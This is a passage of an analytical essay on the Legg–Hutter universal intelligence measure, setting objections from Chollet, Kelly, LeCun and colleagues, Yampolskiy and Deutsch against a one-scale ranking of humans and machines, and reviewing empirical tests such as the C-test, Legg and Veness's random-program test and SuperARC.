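A policy has to cover every possible history, but it can still allow for moods and tiredness to some extent. It may involve chance, so it can reflect the difference between a good day and a bad one, and it may prescribe worse actions after many rounds.

Death is a harder problem, because the environments go on forever. Someone who chose an action every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would choose about 2.5 billion. The tester then needs a convention for what happens after death, such as treating the player as pressing the same button forever. But a program that waits a trillion rounds can be almost as short as one that waits a hundred, so some fairly simple environments start giving rewards only when every human player is dead. An immortal learner would have an advantage there that has little to do with intelligence. Physical computers wear out too,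 but Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can move to new hardware, and that its owners can copy its memories along with its code.

The formula also can't separate intelligence from experience. It starts from an empty history, but an adult comes to the test with decades of knowledge. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. They answer that handling a difficult problem immediately comes from experience, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Under the formula, a player who already knows the tune earns reward from the first note, so she will outscore someone who learns just as fast but has never heard it.

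Genewein and colleagues warn about this for AI systems. AIXI is a method of learning, so they think it should be compared with another, such as a type of neural network together with its training procedure, by average score over a whole lifetime. A trained language model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has already received the same training data.

By the same reasoning, one would compare an adult with a trained system and a newborn with an untrained one. Neither comparison is really even, because evolution has already shaped the newborn's brain and the adult has seen far less text than the trained system. Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years, so the system has had hundreds of times as much to read.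 This difference matters a great deal for judging who learns better but not for judging what a machine can do, and the Legg–Hutter score mixes the two questions.

### Which human, and with what tools

If the player has a laptop, she can write a short program that looks for repetition in the binary digits, and she no longer does worse than the machine. Genewein and colleagues note that technology and education make people more capable, so any threshold based on human performance moves. In the extreme case, people could reach superintelligence at any task by building a superintelligent machine and asking it for the answer. Someone who is free to consult a machine can match its score by copying its actions, so no available machine could rank above people who were allowed to use it and chose to do so.

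A comparison therefore needs a rule about tools. Genewein and colleagues measure AGI against today's median individual, but they measure superintelligence against groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. A superintelligence would have to outperform such groups reliably, and perhaps work ten times as fast. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence of their own. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could add nothing to its performance, but they decide against this, partly because that threshold could be much higher.

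The median person and the group of experts are very different standards. In a society with a hundred trades, where everybody masters one, the median person is untrained at every trade. A machine could match the median at all hundred and still be unable to do any of the jobs. To match the best person at each trade, it would have to equal a hundred people at once. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They put it between their two main categories.

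An organisation can have a Legg–Hutter score, because the definition doesn't depend on where a policy comes from. A company could gather its staff around one keyboard and hold a vote on every button. The score counts rounds, not hours, so each vote could take a week. The proof that some program scores higher applies to the company too, as long as the company sometimes makes mistakes. But a machine that somebody has built could easily rank above the median person and below the best expert, with the company higher still. Anyone who says that a machine is "above humans" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the median person, the best expert or an organisation.

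### Whether people are computable

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that human understanding involves something no program can do. His best-known argument starts from Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of axioms can't prove its own consistency if it covers ordinary arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such systems are consistent, so their understanding can't consist of following one. Critics answer that mathematicians may be following a system whose consistency they can't see. Penrose also proposes an incomputable physics, which Genewein and colleagues note may be related to the collapse of the wave function, the step at which a quantum system takes on a definite state.

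Even if Penrose is right that human minds are incomputable, no person can reach the maximum score in an endless game. Someone who dies after a finite number of actions, and who can receive only finitely many different percepts, can face only finitely many histories. A finite table could list her action after each one, followed by whatever the convention prescribes for dead players. If she sometimes acts by chance, her score is an average over several such tables, so it can't be higher than the best of them. A program can follow any finite table, and no program reaches the maximum. An incomputable mind could therefore escape the third step of the argument only if it were also immortal.

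Incomputable physics could still let people outscore any machine that engineers could build, because a table like this would be far too large to build. Legg and Hutter had this situation in mind when they said that if feasible machines had a ceiling and people scored above it, people must have an incomputable element. The inference is sound if "feasible" covers every device that computable laws of physics allow, because a brain that obeyed those laws would itself be a feasible machine and couldn't score above the ceiling. But if the word covers only computers that someone could build, the inference fails, because a brain might obey computable laws and still take too much computation for any practical computer to imitate.

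Test results alone could never show that people are incomputable, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite record of answers. Someone would also have to prove that the ceiling exists.

### Agents that are part of their world

In the formula, the agent and the environment only exchange symbols, so the environment can't tire the agent out, read its code or copy it. Real people can get tired, and a real machine's code can be read or copied.

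*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, develops a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI considers hypotheses about its environment, whereas this version considers hypotheses about a whole universe that includes the agent. It therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards, and it learns about itself the same way it learns about anything else.

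The change matters when an agent meets something similar to itself. Suppose two identical copies of an AI system play a single round in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. An agent that regards the other player's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. Its copy reasons the same way, so both get 0.2. An agent that knows it is playing its copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, and both get 0.6.

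Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action will cause, which favours defecting. Under evidential decision theory, it chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, which favours cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues argue for the evidential approach and support it with Occam's razor. Describing a universe with two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing one with two unrelated agents, because much of the program can serve for both. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will therefore tend to expect similar agents to act as it does.

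Such an agent can predict others reliably only if its hypotheses include the universe it lives in. That is hard to arrange because this universe may contain equally powerful agents that are trying to predict it. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They prove that, with this oracle, their idealised agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

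The Legg–Hutter score has no place for the game between copies. Each environment in the sum responds to the agent's actions, and it is the same for every agent. It can contain a copy of one particular program, but not a copy of whoever happens to be playing. Against a fixed opponent in a single round, defecting always earns more, so an agent that defects gains a little score from every such environment. In the world, if every agent met its own copy, the agents that cooperate would earn three times as much. (Games with many rounds are different, because a fixed opponent can reward cooperation later.)

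This affects machines more than people, since one AI system may run as millions of identical instances and people don't meet exact copies of themselves. A score that included games between copies would have to give each agent a different opponent. Each agent would then face a different environment, so their results would no longer come from the same test.

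## Objections to placing human ability on a single scale

Legg once called human intelligence "a specific case" of a more global concept, and writers on AI often express this idea by saying that human abilities are a subset of all possible abilities. This could mean that people can do only some of all computable tasks, which hardly anyone disputes. It could also mean that people have less of a single quantity than a machine could have, and a ranking seems to require this second claim.

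### Fewer tasks, or less of something

Suppose there are only four tasks: recognising a friend's face, consoling a child, multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a second, and telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. A person can do only the first two, and a certain program can do only the last two. Each can do only some of the four tasks, which gives no reason to say that either has less of anything than the other.

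The claim about amounts can also be true without the claim about tasks. For example, two runners may enter the same races, and one may be slower in all of them.

Now suppose a bigger program can do all four tasks, including every one the person can do. It can do more tasks than she can, but it may not have more of any single faculty, because it might consist of four separate routines with nothing in common.

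Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar point with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One aims for the best average result across the three sports. Another prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The last assumes that a hidden "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports and tries to build that. Only this engineer's plan depends on a single underlying ability. The story shows that someone can aim for breadth, and measure it, without assuming such an ability, but it can't show that none exists, because Dhar and colleagues decide how each robot turns out.

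Dhar and colleagues count Legg and Hutter's definition among those that look only at breadth of performance. This seems right, because the Legg–Hutter score is an average, and results can be averaged even if they have no common cause. The score can therefore be calculated even if, as one objection holds, human intelligence is really many different things. But the score leaves out which tasks a system fails. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

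To capture such differences, Dhar and colleagues plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and define its generality as 1 divided by the spread of that curve. Generality can't replace the average as a ranking. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond has a generality of about 1.22. One that solves every task up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.43, although it can do everything the first can and more. A fair description therefore needs at least two numbers, which can rank the same systems in different orders.

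### Kelly: there is no ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks any single number for intelligence is a mistake. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept" (Kelly 2017, *The AI Cargo Cult*, WIRED; also published on his site, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*).

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which rises from fish to reptiles, mammals and then people. A more accurate chart puts all living species around the edge of a disk, because they all come from equally long lines of successful ancestors. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either, and challenges anyone who disagrees to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns,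 which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. A calculator excels at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Kelly expects future machines to have similarly uneven abilities, including some kinds of thinking that people have never had, and he would call them alien instead of superhuman.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, leaves open Kelly's claim that machine intelligence will always have several dimensions, but rejects Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless. It gives the example of a center fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Although these are different skills, every major league center fielder is plainly a better player than the post's author, because they are all far better at each one.

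This is dominance over a short list of environments. No agent dominates another over all computable environments, but a list of the things people care about needn't include environments designed to make a particular agent fail. A reader of the post objected that baseball, unlike intelligence, has a well-understood set of component skills. That is true, but we can compare performance on tasks instead. If a machine were better than humans at diagnosing illness, settling quarrels, cooking and everything else that people want done, we wouldn't need to know which mental faculties were involved to rank it above them.

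Kelly anticipated this reply, writing that machines will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better". After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat any individual person at running, lifting or cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. He attributes this to the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a device that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one.

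This makes his position clearer but weaker. If he can predict that no machine will do everything better than people, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, and he is claiming that no machine will fit it. That is a claim about engineering, which the rule about trade-offs doesn't establish. Suppose a person divides 10 units of some mental resource equally between two skills, and a machine divides 100 units the same way. The person has 5 units for each skill and the machine has 50. A specialist machine that put all 100 units into one skill would beat the generalist machine at it, as Kelly says, but the generalist would still beat the person at both. Trade-offs limit what can be done with a fixed amount of resources, but a machine's resources aren't limited to the human amount.

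Being better at everything is also a stricter test than people usually apply. People can't match a squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns, but most would still say they are smarter than squirrels. They evidently tolerate some exceptions, though there is no rule for how many.

Kelly's example of someone who thinks of intelligence as a single line is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who draws it that way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, instead interprets Bostrom as denying that superintelligence requires general intelligence, and as taking no position on what structure of abilities a system would need to outdo people at reaching goals. If that reading is right, one can expect superintelligence without believing that intelligence is a single line.

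Kelly denies the first step of the six-step argument, that intelligence is what the Legg–Hutter score measures. The reply from Princeton CITP reaches a similar conclusion without relying on that step. Kelly also casts doubt on the third step, that people score below the maximum, by asking why humans couldn't already be at the limit of intelligence. The examples of the squirrel and the calculator show that people are below the limit on at least two of his dimensions.

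If ability has many dimensions, Princeton CITP expects machines to overtake people in one dimension after another. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), compared computers to a slowly rising flood and human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand–eye coordination on the peaks. This comparison allows for many abilities but still gives machines a single water level. If machines' abilities are jagged, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, they have no single level, and machines may overtake people at an ability on the peaks while still trailing them at one in the lowlands.

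### Chollet: how fast a system learns, and what

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a given scope of tasks, rather than how well it performs them. His numerical measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

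His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the learner meets situations from a task, gets feedback and produces a "skill program" for that task. During evaluation, the skill program faces new situations and receives a score. For example, a neural network together with its training method is a learner, and the trained network that plays one particular game is a skill program. If two learners begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they couldn't have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

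Chollet separates skill from intelligence because skill is evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must be good at learning. A program may play well because its programmers supplied the knowledge, or because it has had practically unlimited practice. Chollet describes a table that stores past situations and answers each new one with whatever worked in the most similar stored case. With enough data, it could master any video game but would hardly be able to generalise. OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its opening to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

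By this standard, a table of AIXI's moves has no intelligence, since it contains all its answers from the start and learns nothing. Chollet therefore denies the first step of the argument, for a reason close to Block's. The program that works through a list of possible environments does better, because it learns from few observations. But Chollet would want to count its list and weights as prior knowledge, so it isn't clear how intelligent he would consider it.

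Chollet also rejects what he calls Legg and Hutter's "single absolute scale". He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested many people at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, their results would probably correlate, and we could speak of general fitness. But even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Our physical abilities are general only in relation to what humans do, and Chollet thinks the same is true of our mental abilities.

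One of his examples is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points on a map. With few points, people find nearly the best route, and the time they need grows only about as fast as the number of points. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only finding a short route resembles something our ancestors had to do. People also navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

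Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that the tasks people deal with are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", but admits that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective".

Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit, and says that a system could have intelligence beyond ours by generalising better or by covering a broader scope. A system can be ahead of humans in one of these ways but not the other. Suppose a person can learn ten tasks in 10 hours each. A machine that learned the same ten in 5 hours each would be more intelligent over that scope. Another machine might need 20 hours for each of the ten but be able to learn thirty tasks that no human can. Whether it ranks above the person depends on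 which tasks are in the scope.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that "intelligent" should mean the same thing when we compare two AI systems as when we compare two people, and that definitions built around human beings can't meet this requirement. A definition that mentions memory, for instance, would be problematic because we can add memory to a machine but not to a person. Chen proposes that intelligence combines accurate prediction of the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

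Chen's complaint works well against giving IQ tests to machines, but less well against Chollet, who tries to make the comparison fair by basing tests only on assumptions that humans seem to be born with, about objects, other agents, small numbers and simple geometry. Under his rules, nobody should use such a test on a machine with more built-in knowledge than people have. The test can therefore show who learns better from the same starting knowledge, but not what a machine that starts with much more can do. A machine that learns slowly but has had vastly more practice than any person could rank below people on his scale and still take their jobs.

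*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Chollet would probably not object, since he claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. His definition also depends on the choice of reference machine, because its programs run on a fixed universal computer.

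### LeCun and colleagues: people can't see their blind spots

Chollet calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think this is a contradiction and that people shouldn't be called general at all. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's best-known AI researcher, is one of the paper's four authors.

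They consider two reasons for calling people general: an educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole seems able to specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They reply that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what humans do. People feel general because they can't perceive the tasks they are incapable of. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other humans, and it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better.

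The chess example is effective, but chess easily puts a person and a machine on one scale because they can play each other and the better player wins. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that anything similar works across all tasks. They draw the tasks that humans and AI can do as two overlapping regions inside a much larger space, with neither region containing the other. This supports the claim about tasks, but by itself doesn't show whether humans or AI have more of anything.

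According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun had already made this point in those words on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Goldfeder and colleagues report that in this exchange, in December 2025, Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which nobody claims people can do. General intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, means being able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the brain can do that, much as a universal computer can run any program.

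Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two, since they think people have neither. They find it far from obvious that a brain is equivalent to a universal computer. Even if it is, they say, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems and represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

If "general" means able to compute anything with unlimited time and memory, then a very simple computer with an endless supply of paper is as general as a person, and so is any AI system. Generality in Hassabis's sense therefore can't place either people or machines above the other.

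The counting argument doesn't separate humans from machines either. Consider rules that answer yes or no to a pattern of 50 binary digits. There are $2^{50}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{15}$, so there are roughly $2^{10^{15}}$ rules. A computer with a terabyte of memory has about $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so it can represent at most $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ different rules, also an infinitesimal fraction of the total. Every finite machine is a specialist by this standard. Nearly all the missing rules are patternless lists of answers, and no agent could do better than guess on them without having seen the list.

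LeCun has a better example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. The signals still contain the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the picture. He is probably right, though nobody will do the experiment. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn as well from pictures shuffled this way as from ordinary ones, because its design doesn't take account of which points are neighbours. For the same reason, it learns ordinary pictures less efficiently than networks designed to use that information.

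This kind of blind spot does affect a Legg–Hutter score. A program for a simple visual game needs only a short extra instruction to shuffle the screen at random before play begins. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the shuffled game has about a thousandth of the original's weight, which is still vastly more than the weight of a courtroom. In a family of such games, a person would miss rewards that a less specialized learner would collect. LeCun's example therefore supports the third step of the argument and gives some reason to think people may score well below the maximum.

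Goldfeder and colleagues instead deny the first step, rejecting Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in every computable environment. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't apply when environments are weighted unequally. They also argue that a system spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But one ability can serve many tasks. An agent that can remember a string of digits can play every copying game up to the limit of its memory without a separate supply of energy for each. Legg and Hutter also don't require an agent to excel everywhere, since their formula simply gives a low score to one that does badly. Goldfeder and colleagues show that a perfect score would be a poor goal for engineers, but not that the scale can't compare two agents.

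Their own goal is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't want to use human intelligence as the benchmark. They aren't aiming for a higher average over all computable environments, so they would probably reject the sixth step as well. Yet a system that met their definition would, once it had adapted, be better than people at everything people do, which is the kind of superiority Kelly said no machine would have. They would reach it with specialists, and their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold the laundry. But one learner has to be able to turn itself into any of these specialists, so it is hard to see why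 it shouldn't count as general in the ordinary sense.

### Yampolskiy: human level is not general level

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees that people aren't general, but he concludes instead that human-level AI and AGI are different things, although people use the terms interchangeably. He imagines a company that announces human-level AI and lets a customer try it. The system can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the system is still human-level because most people can't do these things either.

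Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test because they can't learn some tasks that narrow AI systems already do. His examples include working out a password from the sound of typing and estimating what a face looks like from a recording of the voice. Human abilities don't include all animal abilities either, since people can't learn to communicate as dolphins do. A true AGI would have every ability that any narrow system could have, so nothing could be above it, and he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same.

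No program can meet this standard. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, another program can run the predictor and produce the opposite digit at every step. The predictor will be wrong every time, however long it has to learn. But the sequence follows a definite rule, and an agent that had this rule among its hypotheses would soon get every digit right. So every program fails to learn something that another program can learn. Limiting the standard to what an agent can learn efficiently, as Yampolskiy does in one place, makes no difference, because producing the sequence takes hardly any more computation per digit than running the predictor.

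His examples of typing sounds and voices show that machines can exceed people at particular tasks. But failing to be general in his sense doesn't place people below machines, because every machine fails too. His standard is an ideal, like AIXI, and all real systems fall short of it to varying degrees.

A definition also can't settle how quickly AI will progress. Yampolskiy argues that if AGI and superintelligence are the same, there is no interval between them, so the debate about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But his definition only moves the interval, which would then fall between human-level AI and AGI, and progress across it could still be slow or fast.

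Yampolskiy doesn't deny any of the six steps. He accepts Legg's definition for the sake of argument and goes further than Legg and Hutter did. In 2020 he wrote that if performance were averaged over all possible problems, a single agent with the combined abilities of existing systems would already outperform any individual person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. His examples of these abilities include translating between hundreds of languages and playing most games well.

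The conclusion may be true, but these reasons don't support it. If all possible problems count equally, every agent gets the same average score. Yampolskiy thinks an agent can avoid this by choosing among many algorithms, but an agent that does so is itself an algorithm, so the no-free-lunch theorem still applies. If simple environments count for more, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, knowing another language adds almost nothing to a score, because a language is a large body of particular facts and any environment that tests it is complex. To score above people, the combined agent would have to beat them at unfamiliar games with simple rules, and skill at translation doesn't show that it would.

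### Deutsch: nothing is beyond explanation

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that machines could surpass people only in speed and memory. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes people as universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any being could understand. He argues partly that the brain is a universal computer, and that any such computer can do whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. People can also make up for a lack of time or memory by using paper, computers and each other's help. He thinks that believing some mind could have explanations we could never understand, even with all this help, is much like believing in the supernatural.

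Deutsch can accept two of the three forms of superintelligence that Yampolskiy takes from Bostrom. A machine could be like a faster human, or like a large group of humans. He denies that the third, a machine that does what humans can't, is possible. He thinks machines could be quicker or have more memory than people, but could not have a different kind of mind. LeCun and Yampolskiy, however, both think that most possible tasks are beyond humans, so a machine could far surpass people by doing more of them.

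Kelly answered arguments from universal computation, although he was addressing people who expect superhuman AI. He says that all thinking is equivalent if we ignore time, but that no real computer has unlimited time or memory, and a delay can be a matter of life or death. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same complaint about Hassabis. Deutsch can reply that he is talking about what people could ever understand, not how long it would take them. That reply protects his claim but makes it less relevant to what machines might do. A company whose system did a century of research in a month would have an overwhelming advantage over its competitors, even if the competitors could eventually understand every result.

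The Legg–Hutter score unexpectedly favors Deutsch's position on this point. It counts rounds rather than hours, so a machine's speed would raise its score only by letting it find better moves.

But understanding everything wouldn't guarantee the best score. Suppose that a program can imitate a particular woman exactly, and that a device uses the imitation to work out which digit she will guess next and then shows the other one. If we explained the device to her in full, she would understand why she was losing and still keep losing, because the imitation would be given the explanation too. She could win half the time by tossing a coin. But a bystander who understood no more than she did could predict every digit with a second copy of the imitation. Deutsch could therefore be completely right about explanation and still have to accept the first five steps of the argument. He would deny the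 sixth. He could say that an agent with a higher score might be better at collecting reward but not more intelligent in the sense that matters to him, because there would be nothing it could understand that people couldn't.

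## What tests and statistics show about people and machines on one scale

Some of these disputes would matter less if people and machines had taken the same test and one side had clearly done better. Nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score, but researchers have built tests from the same mathematics since 1998, several years before the formula existed. Others have studied whether scores on ordinary tests rise and fall together, as we would expect if they depended on a single ability.

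### The C-test

The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998. It looks like part of an IQ test: the player sees a series of letters and has to continue it. The difference is that a program generated each series and calculated its complexity, using Levin's measure, which counts running time as well as program length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

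| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that takes every second letter (a, c, e, g). The designers used a series only if its simplest explanation was clearly simpler than any other explanation that fitted every letter. Without that rule, a test-taker could defend a strange answer, like 58 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule also makes the choice of reference machine less important, because a small change in measured complexity won't change which answer is simplest.

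When people took both the C-test and a standard IQ test, their results correlated highly. This is some evidence that a test based on computation measures what psychologists measure. However, the C-test uses letter series, which are a common type of IQ question, so some correlation is to be expected anyway.

Hernández-Orallo planned to test machines next, but then Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that scored reasonably well on some IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test, which has similar questions, couldn't be universal either. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a later program that looks for simple patterns within the limits of a model of human cognition. It solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, more than the average person solves. Among mathematical packages, Maple and Mathematica each solved 9, and WolframAlpha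 solved 12.

As Legg and Hutter warned, a program can do well on questions like these and be nearly useless at anything else. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) was a reply to a psychologist who had challenged AI researchers to evaluate their systems.

### Random programs as environments

The C-test also gives the player nothing to explore, because the answers don't affect what comes next. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Legg and Joel Veness, makes this objection and describes a test that is much closer to the formula. The test creates environments by writing programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being chosen, so the sampling favours short programs. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

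This saves a lot of work because nobody has to calculate complexities. The C-test's method had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a program of only 15 symbols.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, a program reads the agent's latest actions, computes for up to 1,000 steps, and writes a reward between −100 and 100 followed by an observation. They discarded programs that ran too long or couldn't both read and write. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

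They compared several learning agents with the random agent. The simplest, Freq, records the average reward for each action and ignores everything else. The next three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures. Most of these agents played 10,000 sampled programs. In games of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order, with MC-AIXI at the top. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it could simulate more futures, and the overall pattern stayed the same after small changes to the reference machine.

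MC-AIXI did less well in shorter games, apparently because its model takes a long time to learn. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the test. The original formula avoids having to choose a length by making the timing of rewards part of each environment, but Legg and Veness had to give this up because they couldn't tell whether a random program would keep its total reward below 1.

Legg and Veness showed that an approximate score can rank learning programs sensibly. They admit that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct, and that they tried only one basic reference machine. They didn't test any people, and it's hard to see how they could have. At four seconds a move, a game of 100,000 rounds would take a person 111 hours, and 10,000 games would take about 127 years without a break. Many of the games might also have baffled people, since Legg and Veness looked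 at environments produced by programs of about 30 symbols and found that many "seemed quite incomprehensible".

### Twenty people and Q-learning

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) presents a test that people could finish in about 20 minutes. Each environment has between three and nine cells with random connections. Two characters, Good and Evil, move between cells in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see everything but has to work out which character is which and where Good will go next. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random can expect an average of 0.

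The 20 participants were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each played seven environments, making 350 moves in total. The screen showed cells as coloured squares, the two characters as neutral symbols, and rewards as arrows pointing up or down. A Q-learning program played the same environments.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
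| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The difference in average reward between people and the Q-learning program is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to show that they were equally good. Its published statistics are compatible with anything from a lead of about 0.05 for people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse as the pattern of moves became more complex, so the complexity measure at least partly reflected how hard the environments were.

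The conditions weren't quite equal. Before the test, the researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for the program, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and used the best one. But people could apply what they had learned in one environment to the next, while the program started from scratch each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough. They mainly blame the universal prior, which favours very simple environments that offer little chance to build up knowledge, deal with others or cope with surroundings that react. Legg and Veness suspect instead that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also point out that the environments didn't come from a universal computer, which makes the test quite different from the Legg–Hutter score.

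Rejecting every test on which a simple program does well would leave only tests that confirm the ranking researchers already believed in. This would defeat part of the purpose of a mathematical definition, which was to avoid relying on human opinions about who is intelligent. Legg and Hutter had asked whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, so the result is not surprising under their theory.

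Accepting that Q-learning matched people on the test casts doubt on the last step of the argument, that a higher score means greater intelligence in the sense that matters. Q-learning dates from 1989, and nobody in 2011 thought that a well-tuned version of it could replace university staff. If matching people on the scale means so little, a small lead over them may not mean much either. A defender can correctly answer that seven environments with repeating patterns are a very poor approximation of the full score. But then the study gives no good evidence about where people rank on the real scale, and there is hardly any other evidence.

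### Language models and binary strings

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) applies a more recent test in the same tradition to language models from 2025. The test gave each model 100 short strings of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each string. A correct formula can earn up to 1 point if it captures a real pattern, up to 0.1 if it only lists the positions of the 1s, and up to 0.01 if it copies out the string. Within these limits, more compact formulas earn more, and the final score is the average over all the strings.

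| Model | Real patterns | Lists of positions | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0.004 |
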